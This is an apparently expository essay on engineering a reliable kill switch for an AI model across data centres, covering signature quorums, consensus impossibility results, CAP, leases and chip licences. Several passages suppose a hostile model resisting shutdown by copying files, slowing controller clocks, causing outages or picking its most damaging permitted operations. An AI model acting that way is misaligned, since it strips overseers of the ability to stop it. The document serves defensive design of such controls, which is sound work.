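Quorum intersection ensures that a restart needs the signature of at least one honest keyholder who signed the stop. This prevents a premature restart only if that person refuses to sign. The Stanford slides assume that honest members cannot change their votes, which software can enforce in a consensus protocol. But keyholders are supposed to change their minds once the danger has passed, and an honest one may do so too early.

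Signers could approve a restart by mistake. The monitoring device might sign a stop because it detects the model copying files. The copying ends once the machines halt, so a badly designed device would then report that all is well and sign the restart. An auditor might believe a false report that engineers have repaired the model. A regulator who signed the stop might leave the job, and the successor might never see the original evidence.

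Let q be the largest number of honest stop signers who would wrongly approve the same restart. The overlap between the two certificates must then include at least one more honest keyholder, so the condition becomes

k_s + k_r ≥ n + f + q + 1.

With n = 7, f = 2 and q = 1, the stop and restart thresholds must add up to eleven. If a restart requires all seven signatures, a stop needs four instead of three. If both a stop and a restart must remain possible when two keyholders refuse to sign, the minimum number of keyholders rises to 3f + q + 1, which is eight. If one false report can fool every honest signer, no pair of thresholds prevents the restart.

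The company can reduce q by requiring each restart order to include the evidence for the original stop and an independent review of the repair. It could also let the monitoring device sign stops but not restarts. That would prevent the device from approving a restart just because the halted machines are quiet, but a three-signature stop would no longer be safe from a premature restart. If the device and two bribed officers signed the stop, no honest person would have signed it, and all six people could approve the restart without any of them reversing an honest decision. Requiring four signatures for a stop and all six people's for a restart would restore the overlap.

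## Why agreement to stop cannot be guaranteed without timing assumptions

Signature thresholds determine whether a stop or a restart is valid, but the controllers may still have to agree on one action. Suppose each data centre holds part of a hospital's records, and the company wants all three centres to halt or all three to continue. At noon each controller votes to halt or continue, depending on the certificates it has received, and all three must then commit to the same outcome. If the network is asynchronous and one controller may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that they will ever do so.

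### A vote that can repeat forever

The controllers might use the following procedure, which adapts one by Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*. It runs in numbered rounds:

1. Each controller sends its vote to the other two, and waits until it has two votes, counting its own.
2. If the two votes agree, it sends the others a proposal for that outcome. If they differ, it sends a blank message.
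3. It waits until it has two of these second messages, counting its own. If both are proposals, it decides on the proposed outcome for good. If one is a proposal, it changes its vote to match. If both are blank, it votes to halt. The next round then begins.

The controllers wait for two messages rather than three because the third controller may have crashed. Proposals in the same round cannot conflict, because only one outcome can have two of the three votes. If one controller decides after receiving two proposals, each of the others will receive at least one of those proposals, adopt the same outcome and decide on it in the next round.

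Suppose A votes to halt, and B and C vote to continue. A and C receive each other's votes first, so each has two different votes and sends a blank message. B receives C's vote first and proposes continuing. In the third step, A receives C's blank message first and votes to halt. C receives B's proposal and votes to continue. B has its own proposal and a blank message, so it also votes to continue.

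The votes are now the same as at the start. If the messages arrive in this order in every round, the controllers never decide, although none of them has crashed and every message arrives eventually. Making "halt" the default does not prevent this.

### The exact theorem

A better procedure might avoid this particular run, but Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that every procedure has a run like it. Their theorem, known as FLP, covers any system of two or more processes that meets these conditions:

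- The processes are deterministic, so a process's state and the message it receives fully determine what it does next.
- Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, such as a vote to continue or to halt, and can never change a decision.
- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once to any process that keeps checking for messages. Delivery can take any finite time, and messages can arrive out of order.
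- The processes have no synchronized clocks and cannot detect whether another process has crashed or is just slow.
- At most one process crashes, and it does nothing worse than stop.
- No two processes decide differently.
- Both outcomes are possible, though perhaps from different starting votes.

Every such protocol has a run in which at most one process crashes, every message to a working process arrives, and no process ever decides.

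The theorem is strong because it applies even when the goal is modest and the conditions are favourable. Fischer and colleagues required only that at least one process eventually decide. They also let a process send a message to all the others in a single step that a crash cannot interrupt, which real networks usually don't guarantee.

### The proof with three controllers

A state of the system consists of the contents of each controller's memory and the messages in transit. A state is undecided if both outcomes are still reachable from it, and settled if only one is. A state can be settled before any controller can tell. We assume, for contradiction, that some protocol always leads to a decision even if one controller crashes.

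The first step is to find an undecided starting state. A sensible protocol would continue if all three controllers voted to continue, and halt if all three voted to halt. We can start with three votes to continue and change A's vote to "halt", then B's, then C's. If every starting state were settled, one of these changes, say B's, would have to switch the outcome.

If B crashes before it sends anything, A and C must still decide without any information about B's vote. They can therefore take the same steps and reach the same decision whichever way B voted, so B's vote cannot have settled the outcome, and at least one of the two starting states must be undecided. The same argument works for any protocol in which both outcomes are possible, because changing one vote at a time can turn any starting state into any other.

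The second lemma applies to any undecided state in which a message m is waiting for B. It shows that the network can deliver m, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the system undecided.

Suppose this were false, so that delivering m settled the outcome however long the network delayed it. Then delivering m must settle the outcome as halting in some cases and as continuing in others. Take any run from the undecided state whose outcome is halting. If the run includes the delivery of m, that delivery must have settled the outcome as halting. If it does not, the network can deliver m afterwards, and the outcome is still halting. The same argument applies to runs whose outcome is continuing.

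So there are two states, X and Y, one step apart, such that delivering m in one commits the controllers to continuing and delivering it in the other commits them to halting. In the step from X to Y, some controller either receives another message, m′, or checks for messages and receives none.

In the first case, a controller other than B, say A, takes this step. Because m and m′ go to different controllers, the system reaches the same state whichever message arrives first. But if m arrives first, the system passes through a state settled on continuing, and if m′ arrives first, it ends in a state settled on halting. This is a contradiction, because the final state cannot be settled on both continuing and halting.

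In the second case, B takes the step. The order can now matter, because B might react differently depending on which message it receives first. The proof handles this case using the possibility of a crash. Suppose B stops responding at X. A and C then have to continue without it until one of them decides. Call the resulting state Z.

But B may only have been slow. If B now resumes and receives m, the system reaches the same state as if B had received m at X and the others had then taken their steps, so the outcome is to continue. If B instead receives m′ and then m, the system reaches the same state as if it had gone through Y, so the outcome is to halt. Both outcomes are therefore still possible at Z, which contradicts the final decision that one controller has already made there, so the lemma is true.

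The endless run starts in the undecided starting state, with the controllers in a queue. The first controller receives its oldest waiting message, after any other steps the second lemma requires to keep the system undecided. That controller then moves to the back of the queue, and the process repeats with the next one. Every controller keeps working and every message eventually arrives, but no controller ever decides.

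No controller crashes in this run. Gilbert and Lynch emphasize in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that even the possibility of faults prevents a system from guaranteeing both agreement (a safety property) and an eventual decision (a liveness property).

### Which stop procedures the theorem covers

The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always gives the same answer. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) generalizes FLP and defines consensus as requiring a single output in each run and at least two possible outputs across runs. The company could program all three controllers to halt at the end of the year whatever happens. They would not need to exchange any messages, but they would be following a schedule rather than making a decision. The default in the voting example is not a fixed answer, because the controllers can still decide to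 continue.

A one-way stop also escapes, because no controller ever commits to continuing.

The theorem still applies to controllers that use timeouts, unless the design also assumes something about message delays. Suppose each controller follows its own vote if it has heard nothing from the others for ten seconds. If A votes to halt, B and C vote to continue, and a slow network delays all messages for eleven seconds, A halts while B and C continue. The rule is safe only under the assumption that messages never take longer than ten seconds.

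*Odontoceti* (2025) notes that deterministic consensus protocols on partially synchronous networks need timeouts to make progress. Using a timeout to start a new attempt at agreement is safer than using it to decide the outcome, because a timeout that is too short then wastes time but cannot make the controllers disagree.

The timing of the crash matters as well. If controllers could never crash, each could wait for all three votes and follow the majority. Fischer and colleagues also gave a protocol that works on an asynchronous network if a majority of processes are working and any crashes happened before the protocol began. With three controllers, each sends its name to the others and waits to hear from one of them. Each then sends out its vote and the name of the controller it heard from, and waits for the same information from every controller it has heard from, directly or indirectly.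 The working controllers can then all identify the same group of at least two that heard from one another and from no controller outside the group, and they apply a fixed rule to that group's votes.

But if a member of the group announces itself and then crashes, the others could wait for it forever. Fischer and colleagues call an interval in which one crash can have this effect a "window of vulnerability", and their theorem implies that every asynchronous protocol for committing database transactions has one. An attacker who can crash only one controller could time the crash to fall within that window.

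### How likely an endless run is

The theorem proves that an endless run exists, but such a run may be very unlikely. Suppose each controller in the voting example is equally likely to hear first from either of the other two, independently at each step. The chance that the votes are still split after r rounds is then 1.5 × (1/4)ʳ, which is about 0.15% after five rounds and about 1.4 in a million after ten.

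*Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) studies networks of this kind, where delays have no bound but messages arrive in a random order. It presents a deterministic protocol that never causes disagreement and decides with probability 1 if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine. It also reports that some asynchronous consensus protocols designed to use random coin tosses have run without them for long periods in commercial networks and have not stalled.

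That experience is reassuring about ordinary congestion, but not about an attacker who can choose which messages to delay. Even an attacker who controls only some participants may influence the order of messages. In an early version of the model, the network picked messages at random, and Byzantine participants could bias the choice by sending huge numbers of them. Danezis and colleagues solved this by having the network pick a random sender-recipient pair instead. A company would have to check whether heavy senders can bias the order on its own network.

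Fischer and colleagues concluded that their theorem did not rule out consensus in practice, but that designers needed more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements, such as a decision with probability 1. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey of the two decades after FLP, lists four ways around the theorem: randomization, timing assumptions, stronger synchronization mechanisms, and failure detectors. A failure detector gives processes information about which of them have crashed. According to Gilbert and Lynch, the weakest one that makes consensus possible essentially provides a leader election service. A fully asynchronous network cannot supply the information that such a detector needs.

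### Tossing coins

In Ben-Or's original procedure, a controller that receives only blank messages tosses a coin to choose its next vote. In the run that repeated forever, A would toss a coin in every round. Half the time it would land on "continue", so all three votes would match and the controllers would decide in the next round. The chance of ten tosses in a row without a "continue" is 1 in 1,024.

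An attacker could reorder messages in response to the coin tosses. But Ben-Or proved that the controllers still decide with probability 1 as long as a majority of them keep working, even if the attacker knows everything about the system and controls all message delays. An endless run is still possible, but it has probability zero because the attacker cannot predict future tosses and plan around them.

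Tolerating Byzantine controllers requires more participants. Ben-Or's second protocol needs more than five times as many controllers as there are corrupt ones, so tolerating one would take six. Ben-Or did not know whether fewer would suffice. Fischer and colleagues cite a protocol by Bracha, published soon afterwards, that would need only four.

Randomization does not guarantee agreement by a deadline. Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds could grow exponentially with the number of participants, although it stays constant if the number of faulty participants grows no faster than the square root of the total. With only three controllers the number of rounds should be small, but on an asynchronous network each round can take any length of time. The company could therefore promise that the controllers will almost certainly agree eventually, but not that they will agree within 60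 seconds.

### Waiting for the network to settle

Dwork and colleagues kept the controllers deterministic and instead assumed partial synchrony, in which a known bound on message delay holds only after the network stabilizes. Consensus despite f crashes is then possible if and only if there are at least 2f + 1 participants, so three controllers can tolerate one crash.

In their protocol, the controllers take turns as leader, and each turn has four rounds. A controller can lock an outcome, which means that it refuses to accept the other one for now. Leaving aside a check that the outcome is consistent with the original votes, a turn with three controllers works as follows:

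1. Each controller tells the leader which outcomes it can accept.
2. If at least two controllers can accept the same outcome, the leader asks all of them to lock it.
3. Each controller that receives the request locks the outcome and confirms. If the leader receives two confirmations, counting its own, it decides.
4. The controllers tell one another about their locks. A controller releases its lock if it learns of a lock on the other outcome from the same turn or a later one.

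Suppose A leads and decides to halt. At least two controllers have then locked "halt", so at most one can accept continuing. A later leader needs two controllers to accept an outcome before proposing it, so no later leader can propose continuing, and the locks on "halt" stay in place. This argument holds for any message delay, so network problems cannot make the controllers disagree.

Progress depends on the delays. Before the network settles, requests and confirmations can be lost, and many turns in a row can fail. Once it has settled, every working controller decides within 4(N + 1) rounds, where N is the number of controllers, or 16 rounds for three controllers. The work received the Dijkstra Prize from DISC (2007), a distributed computing conference. According to the prize citation, safety can hold at all times, while stable periods allow progress.

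An attacker can exploit this dependence. Danezis and colleagues point out that protocols based on partial synchrony can stop making progress during a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods the network with traffic. The attacker could delay the controllers' decision for as long as the attack lasted, although the controllers would not reach conflicting decisions.

The number of controllers also limits what partial synchrony can achieve. To tolerate one crash, a system with only two controllers must let each decide alone. If they had voted differently and the link between them was slow, they would reach different decisions. Two data centres with one controller each therefore cannot both tolerate a crash and guarantee agreement.

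Three controllers are not enough if one may be Byzantine. Suppose A votes to continue, C votes to halt, and B is Byzantine. The network delays all messages between A and C. B tells A that it voted to continue and tells C that it voted to halt. A must be able to decide without C, which may have crashed, so A continues. C halts for the same reason. Signatures don't prevent this, because B can sign both votes. Dwork and colleagues proved that tolerating f Byzantine participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total, with or without signatures. With four controllers, their protocol for signed messages decides within 20 rounds after the network settles.

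### From rounds to seconds

On a synchronous network, the controllers know the maximum message delay from the start. One round of messages is still not enough if a controller may crash. Suppose the rule is to halt if any controller votes to halt. Only A votes to halt, and it crashes after sending its vote to B but before sending it to C. If the controllers decided after one round, B would halt and C would continue. A second round lets B pass A's vote on to C.

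Agreement can take longer if more controllers can crash. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives a proof that any consensus protocol that tolerates f crashes has a run of at least f + 1 rounds, provided there are at least f + 2 participants. The proof uses undecided states, as FLP does. In each round, the attacker crashes one participant after its message has reached some of the others but not all, which keeps the outcome open for another round. To produce the longest runs, the attacker has to spread the crashes out. Randomization makes such long runs much less likely but does not eliminate them.

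A protocol that can also tolerate asynchronous periods needs one more round. Dutta and Guerraoui (2005) proved in *The inherent price of indulgence* that such a protocol needs at least f + 2 rounds for all participants to decide, even in runs where the network is synchronous throughout. Gilbert and Lynch cite a later proof that f + 2 synchronous rounds are enough if fewer than half the participants crash.

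With the earlier limits of two seconds for message delivery and one second for clock differences, each round takes three seconds. The table shows the longest the controllers might need, using 2f + 1 controllers to tolerate f crashes.

| Crashes tolerated (f) | Controllers | Known bound, f + 1 rounds | Bound holds eventually, f + 2 rounds | Dwork and colleagues' basic protocol, 4(N + 1) rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
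| 1 | 3 | 6 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| 2 | 5 | 9 s | 12 s | 72 s |
| 3 | 7 | 12 s | 15 s | 96 s |

The times in the last two columns are measured from when the network settles, so they don't give a deadline measured from the stop certificate. The last column gives the time for a simple version of the protocol. Dwork and colleagues explain how to reduce that time to a multiple of f rounds by having controllers announce their decisions.

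All these times depend on the assumed delay. If engineers allow for messages that take 30 seconds, each round takes 31 seconds and even the two-round protocol takes 62. It would miss a 60-second deadline even if every message arrived in a tenth of a second.

### Why network speed limits fault tolerance

Ideally, the controllers would decide faster when the network is faster. Let Δ be the longest delay that the designers assume, and δ the longest delay that actually occurs. *Hybrid Consensus* (Pass and Shi, 2017) calls a protocol responsive if the time it takes to confirm a decision depends on δ but not on Δ. Pass and Shi proved that no responsive protocol can tolerate a third or more corrupt participants.

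To prevent conflicting decisions when a controller may be corrupt, the others must sometimes wait for the full Δ, the longest time a message can take. Suppose Δ is 30 seconds, and a protocol for three controllers always decides within one second if messages take a tenth of a second, even if one controller is corrupt. A votes to continue, C votes to halt, and B is corrupt. Messages between A and C take the full 30 seconds, while B answers both quickly and tells each that it votes the same way. To A, this looks the same as a fast network on which C is corrupt and silent, so A decides to continue within one second. C decides to halt just as quickly, for the same reason. They can discover the conflict only after 30 seconds, when both decisions are already final.

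Pass and Shi proved their theorem for systems that anyone can join, such as Bitcoin, where recipients cannot verify who sent a message. It holds even if the protocol knows the exact number of participants. The company has a fixed list of controllers with known keys, but Attiya and Welch (2023), in *Bounds on Worst-Case Responsiveness for Agreement Algorithms*, found a similar limit for that setting. If there are n participants, of whom f may be corrupt, and n is between f + 2 and 3f, the worst-case time is at least

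⌊(3f − n)/2⌋ × δ + Δ,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For three controllers, one of them corrupt, this is Δ, or 30 seconds in the example.

With n ≥ 3f + 1, the wait for Δ is unnecessary. Attiya and Welch start with a low guess at the delay and double it until the controllers decide. They apply this method to protocols by Dwork and colleagues that are safe whatever the delays, so a guess that is too low cannot cause disagreement. The total time is at most proportional to f × δ. If controllers can only crash or fail to send messages, n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough.

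The company could therefore keep three controllers and decide at network speed, as long as controllers fail only by crashing. If it also wants to tolerate a corrupt controller, it can either accept the wait or add a fourth controller, which would need only to vote, not run any part of the model. Even then, a decision cannot be instantaneous. *Good-case Latency of Byzantine Broadcast* (2021) shows that spreading one value from an honest sender takes at least 2δ, because recipients must receive the value and then compare what they received.

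Some protocols are fast when few participants are actually corrupt, and slower otherwise. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a participant can safely decide without waiting for Δ if it hears from more than (n + f)/2 participants, because these include a majority of the honest ones. If seven controllers are designed to tolerate three corrupt ones, a controller must hear from six to skip the wait. The controllers can decide at network speed if the leader is honest and at most one controller is corrupt, but a second corrupt controller can force them to wait. With three controllers, one silent controller is enough to force the wait.

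Protocols that tolerate between a third and a half of their participants being corrupt rely on Δ for agreement as well as for progress, so if a message takes longer than Δ, the controllers could make conflicting decisions. A higher Δ makes this less likely but slows decisions down. A one-way stop avoids the problem.

The limit would matter more if the keyholders themselves had to reach consensus, for example on whether a stop or a restart came first. People may need two hours to answer at night, so Δ, the assumed maximum delay, would be two hours. If the seven keyholders wanted to tolerate three corrupt members, Attiya and Welch's bound is δ + Δ, where δ is the actual delay, so agreement could take more than two hours even if every honest member answered within minutes. If they tolerated only two, they could agree as fast as the honest members answered, but a regulator who missed the alert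 while asleep would count as one of the two.

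## Machines cut off from the keyholders, and permission that expires

The controllers can put off a joint decision until their messages get through, but the model keeps running while they wait. Suppose a digger cuts C's only cable at noon, and nobody knows how long the repair will take. C's controller then has to decide, without news from the keyholders, whether to keep its machines running or halt them.

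By 12:05 the controller has received nothing for five minutes. The keyholders may be content with the model, or four of them may have signed a stop order that cannot reach C. As with the single keyholder's delayed order, the controller cannot tell the two cases apart. It risks missing a stop order if it keeps the machines running and acting without authorization if it halts them.

### The CAP theorem

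This argument adapts a proof about web services. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer suggested that such services face a trade-off between consistency, availability and partition tolerance (CAP). Gilbert and Lynch call a service consistent if every response is correct, as though one central server had handled all the requests in turn, and available if every request eventually receives a response. Partition tolerance means that the network may delay or lose messages between the servers. Gilbert and Lynch proved that no service can guarantee both consistency and availability on such a network if clients can read and change a stored value.

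In the proof, the network loses every message from one server, p₁, to the others. A client has stored either v₁ or v₂ at p₁, and another client requests the value from a different server, p₂. However long p₂ waits, it cannot determine which value was stored, so it must either risk a wrong answer or never answer.

For C, the stored value is "run" or "stop", and the machines read it before each piece of work. A server that never responds at least returns no wrong values. C's controller can't stay neutral by not responding, because machines that get no response do no work, which amounts to a halt.

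Gilbert and Lynch point out that on an asynchronous network, a long enough delay has the same effect as a partition, so a server that must eventually answer can be wrong even if every message arrives. Similarly, C's controller could miss a stop, or halt a harmless model, even if the cable is intact and no messages are lost.

### What survives criticism of CAP

Engineers often shorten the theorem to "pick any two" of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, objects that partition tolerance is an assumption that partitions can happen, not something a design can provide. If a vendor advertised a "partition-tolerant" stop mechanism, the company would still have to ask what the machines do when the cable breaks.

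"Availability" also causes confusion. Engineers usually mean the share of time that a service works, which they measure afterwards. In the theorem, it means that every working server eventually answers, however late. A service can therefore have excellent uptime without meeting the theorem's definition, or meet it while taking a week to answer.

Kleppmann also found an error in Gilbert and Lynch's original proof. The proof assumed that the change to the stored value finishes before the other client requests that value. But the algorithm determines when the change finishes, and could delay it until the network recovers. If every partition ends eventually, the algorithm can satisfy both consistency and availability by waiting, so the original theorem holds only if a partition can last forever.

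The definition of availability has another loophole, since it requires nothing of failed servers. An algorithm could therefore shut down every server in the smaller part of a divided network and count them as failed. Kleppmann notes that this defeats the purpose of the theorem, which is about servers that keep working while isolated. But shutting down an isolated centre is a reasonable design for a stop mechanism.

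Kleppmann's repaired version assumes that servers never crash, that the network can lose any message, and that every operation must finish in finite time. Under these assumptions, some run gives an out-of-date answer even though every message in it eventually arrives. In one such run, the network holds back all messages while one server changes the value and another then reads it. Both operations must still finish, so the reader gets the old value, and the messages arrive only afterward.

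Kleppmann doubts that this result is very useful, and prefers to ask how the time an operation takes depends on network delay. A two-hour partition then counts as a two-hour delay, either to C's work or to a stop order. None of Kleppmann's criticisms removes the dilemma at C, because the machines are either working or idle at 12:05, whether or not engineers repair the cable at 14:00.

Kleppmann expects most real partitions to end, because they come from random faults rather than from someone who destroys messages indefinitely. A company that wants to stop a hostile model or protect a hospital from an attacker cannot rely on a partition ending.

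### Why acknowledgements do not help

Acknowledgements cannot remove the uncertainty, even if C's controller acknowledges every message it receives and the keyholders acknowledge the acknowledgements. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* shows why with a puzzle about two generals, in a form it credits to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army, camped on separate hills, will win only if they attack together. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger on any trip. Even if every message gets through, neither general can ever safely decide to attack.

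Suppose the company wants B and C to halt together or not at all. B proposes a halt at 12:30, but will not halt unless it knows that C has received the proposal. C acknowledges the proposal, but will not halt unless it knows that B has received the acknowledgement, and so on.

The proof covers every possible exchange of messages. Suppose some procedure guarantees that B and C either both halt or both keep running, and take the run in which they halt after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message acts the same whether or not it arrives, so the sender would still halt if the network lost it. The recipient would then have to halt too. B and C could therefore halt after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of run. The fewest can't be zero either, because C would then halt without receiving notice of any order. No controller crashes in this argument, whereas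 the FLP theorem assumes that the network loses no messages but one controller may crash.

One-way stops don't require B and C to act together, so B can halt as soon as it has a certificate. An acknowledgement from C confirms that C has the order, but a missing one doesn't show whether C has it, since the network could have lost either the order or the reply. Resending the order helps only against random losses. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of going missing, the chance of losing all ten copies would be 10⁻²⁰, but a cut cable would block all ten.

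### How a lease works

The keyholders and the controllers can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that silence means "stop". They can do this with leases. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced them for shared files. A server gives a computer a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds, during which the computer can use its own copy without checking whether the file has changed. A change to the file needs the approval of every leaseholder. If one is unreachable, the server waits for that leaseholder's lease to expire and then makes the change, so a broken link delays a change by no more than the length of the lease.

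Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would eliminate 90% of the messages needed to keep unshared files consistent, compared with checking every time, and that longer leases would save little more.

In the example, a stop corresponds to the change in the file. With a lease of length L and a k-of-n rule for renewing it, C's controller works as follows:

1. It sends the keyholders a request that names the data centre and contains L and a fresh random number, and notes the time on its own clock.
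2. Keyholders who are content for the model to run sign the request. Those who want it to stop don't.
3. When the controller has valid signatures on the request from k different keyholders, it sets the lease to expire L after the time it noted.
4. Before each piece of work, it checks that the lease has not expired.
5. It sends a new request every minute, so a new lease normally begins long before the old one ends.
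6. If its clock reaches the expiry time, it halts the machines.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing old signatures or collecting them in advance. The company must also decide whether a new lease can restart the machines after a halt. If it can, k signatures are enough to restart the machines as well as to renew a lease, and the company may want a stricter rule.

Controllers can use leases and still obey stop certificates. A certificate then halts every reachable centre within seconds, and any centre it cannot reach halts when its lease expires.

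### How long the machines can run after the last renewal

Suppose the keyholders decide at time t to stop the model, and fewer than k of them sign any later request. Only requests that the controller made by time t can then produce a lease, and such a lease ends when the controller's clock has advanced by L since the request. If the clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction ρ, this takes at most L/(1 − ρ) of real time. With h for the time the controller needs to halt the machines, they stop no later than

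t + L/(1 − ρ) + h.

For a ten-minute lease and a clock that drifts by at most 100 parts per million, L/(1 − ρ) is 600/0.9999 = 600.06 seconds, so drift adds at most 0.06 seconds. If the controller takes five seconds to halt the machines, they stop within 605.06 seconds. With a one-week lease, drift would add only about a minute.

The starting point of the lease matters much more. If the controller counted ten minutes from the arrival of the signatures, an attacker could intercept four signatures and deliver them an hour later, giving C a new lease long after the keyholders had changed their minds. Counting from the request prevents this, but the time spent collecting signatures then comes out of the lease. If collection takes three minutes, only seven remain. Gray and Cheriton similarly subtract message delays and an allowance for clock differences, and note that large delays can leave a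 short lease with no useful time.

The keyholders could instead give permission that expires at a stated time, such as 12:10. C's clock would then need to show the correct time as well as run at the correct speed. If it were one second behind, the machines would run for one second too long.

A slow clock is more dangerous than a fast one. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a computer with a slow clock may keep using an expired lease, while one with a fast clock only sends unnecessary requests. If the model could make C's clock run at half speed, a ten-minute permission would last twenty minutes. The company could install two separate clocks and halt the machines when either reaches the expiry time. The model would then have to slow both clocks, but a single fast clock could halt C too early.

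### Who can halt the model, and who can keep it running

A lease reverses the effect of a signature. The table compares the two designs for seven keyholders and a threshold of five.

| | Five signatures stop the model | Five signatures renew the lease |
|---|---|---|
| To stop a dangerous model | Five keyholders sign | Three keyholders withhold their signatures |
| To halt a harmless model | Five false signatures | Three refusals or absences |
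| To keep a dangerous model running | Three refusals or absences | Five false signatures |
| If nobody can reach the data centre | The model keeps running | The model halts when the lease expires |

In general, any k keyholders can keep the model running, and any n − k + 1 can halt it by withholding their signatures. The numbers of missing and corrupt keyholders that the rule tolerates still add up to n − 1, as they did when a controller counted silence as a vote to stop. A lease therefore keeps the trade-off but changes which failures cause which harm.

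Leases also let people who hold no key halt C by jamming the renewals for longer than the lease. Because the controller renews every minute, C normally has between nine and ten minutes left when the jamming starts, so ten minutes of jamming is always enough. An extortionist could do this repeatedly without stealing anything. Under the stop-certificate design, the same attack would keep a dangerous model running for as long as the jamming lasted. With leases, a model that tried to avoid a stop by disabling C's network would halt itself.

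People cannot sign renewals every ten minutes, because a year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods and keyholders have to sleep. Even if each keyholder were unreachable only 5% of the time, independently in every period, a four-of-seven renewal with one attempt per lease would fail about ten times a year. Each keyholder would therefore need a device that signs automatically until its owner tells it to stop.

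Automatic signing weakens the lease's protection, because a sleeping keyholder now counts as approving. Under a four-of-seven rule, four keyholders have to tell their devices to stop signing to let the lease expire, the same number needed to sign a stop certificate. The lease still halts C if the cable breaks, but it no longer protects against inattentive keyholders. As a compromise, each device could stop signing twelve hours after its owner last checked in. People would then renew their approval twice a day, while the devices renewed the leases every minute.

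### Choosing the length of a lease

A longer lease lets C keep running through longer outages, but it also lets a dangerous model run for longer. Suppose C loses contact with the keyholders 12 times a year, for 20 minutes on average, and has a full lease of L minutes at the start of each outage. It then halts in every outage longer than L. How often this happens depends on how outage lengths vary around their average, so the table compares two assumed distributions. The share of outages longer than L is e^(−L/20) in the first, where very long outages almost never happen, and 1/(1 + L/20)² in the second, where they are less rare.

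| Lease length | Unwanted halts per year, long outages very rare | Unwanted halts per year, long outages less rare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 hour | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 hours | 0.00007 | 0.07 |
| 1 day | Practically none | 0.002 |

Let H be the harm from one unwanted halt and R the harm from each minute that a dangerous model runs after the keyholders want it stopped. Let q be the number of emergencies per year in which C can stop only by letting its lease expire. The expected yearly loss is then at most

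12 × P(outage longer than L) × H + q × R × L.

If long outages are very rare, this is lowest when L = 20 × ln(12H/(20qR)). Suppose an unwanted halt does as much harm as ten minutes of dangerous running, and C has to rely on expiry once in ten years. The best lease is then 82 minutes, or 79 with the other distribution, so the company would not need to know much about rare outages. If C had to rely on expiry once a year, the best lengths would fall to 36 and 26 minutes. This is a good reason to let controllers accept stop certificates too, because otherwise every emergency would depend on expiry.

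The distribution matters more if an unwanted halt is very harmful. If such a halt did as much harm as 1,000 minutes of dangerous running, and C relied on expiry once in ten years, the best lease would last about three hours under one distribution and seven under the other. A year's record of a dozen outages would not show which distribution was right.

The calculation also assumes that outages are accidental and unrelated to emergencies. An attacker who wants to halt C will jam the network until the lease expires. A dangerous model might cause an outage itself, and stopping it would then depend on the lease in most emergencies. A second route to the keyholders, such as a satellite link, may protect against deliberate jamming better than a longer lease.

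### Counting operations instead of minutes

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares permission that expires after a set time with permission that covers a set number of operations, because an AI agent can do a great deal in ten minutes. In one simulated setting, a sales agent performs 100 operations per tick, the simulator's unit of time, and the authority revokes its permission at the start. The agent performed 6,000 unauthorized operations when its permission lasted 60 ticks, 500 when a revocation message took five ticks to arrive, and 50 when it had permission for 50 operations at a time.

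The simulation largely restates Parakhin's formulas. The agent works at a fixed speed, so the results are 100 × 60, 100 × 5 and the limit of 50. All ten runs of each method gave identical numbers, which Parakhin takes as proof that the formulas are exact. The identical results confirm that the program implements the formulas, but provide no evidence about real agents or networks. In a fourth method, the agent checked its permission every 23 ticks and performed 2,400 unauthorized operations. Parakhin reports that this also matches the formula exactly, but the match assumes a message delay of one tick. With the five-tick delay specified for this setting, the formula gives 2,800.

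The advantage of counting operations depends on the agent's speed. In another of Parakhin's settings, ten banking agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. A limit of 60 operations per permission allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorized operations, slightly more than the 29.9 under a 120-tick lease. An agent that performs v operations per tick can perform v × L operations during a lease of L ticks, so a limit of N operations gives a tighter guarantee only if v exceeds N/L. The company could impose both limits and halt the machines when either runs out.

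A limit on operations needs no clock, so a slow clock cannot extend it. But it sets no deadline, because an idle model can save its remaining operations and use them a month later. Parakhin also warns that the limit restricts the number of operations, not the harm they do. A hostile agent could choose the 50 most damaging operations, and one might be enough to send an important file to an outside server.

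Parakhin estimates that renewal adds 2% overhead, because one operation in 50 requires a new permission. This understates the delay for a fast agent. At 100 operations per tick, the sales agent uses up its permission in half a tick. If it then waits one tick for the next, the renewal time Parakhin assumes, it is idle two-thirds of the time. It could request the next permission early, but it might then hold two at once and perform up to 100 unauthorized operations.

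### Operating licences for AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed building expiring permission into the chips themselves. Each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. The licence would be a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. The main near-term purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired.

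According to CNAS, leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but their makers had not typically designed them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. In September 2026 Axios still described the licence as a proposal for the ultimate kill switch and repeated that the technology needed hardening.

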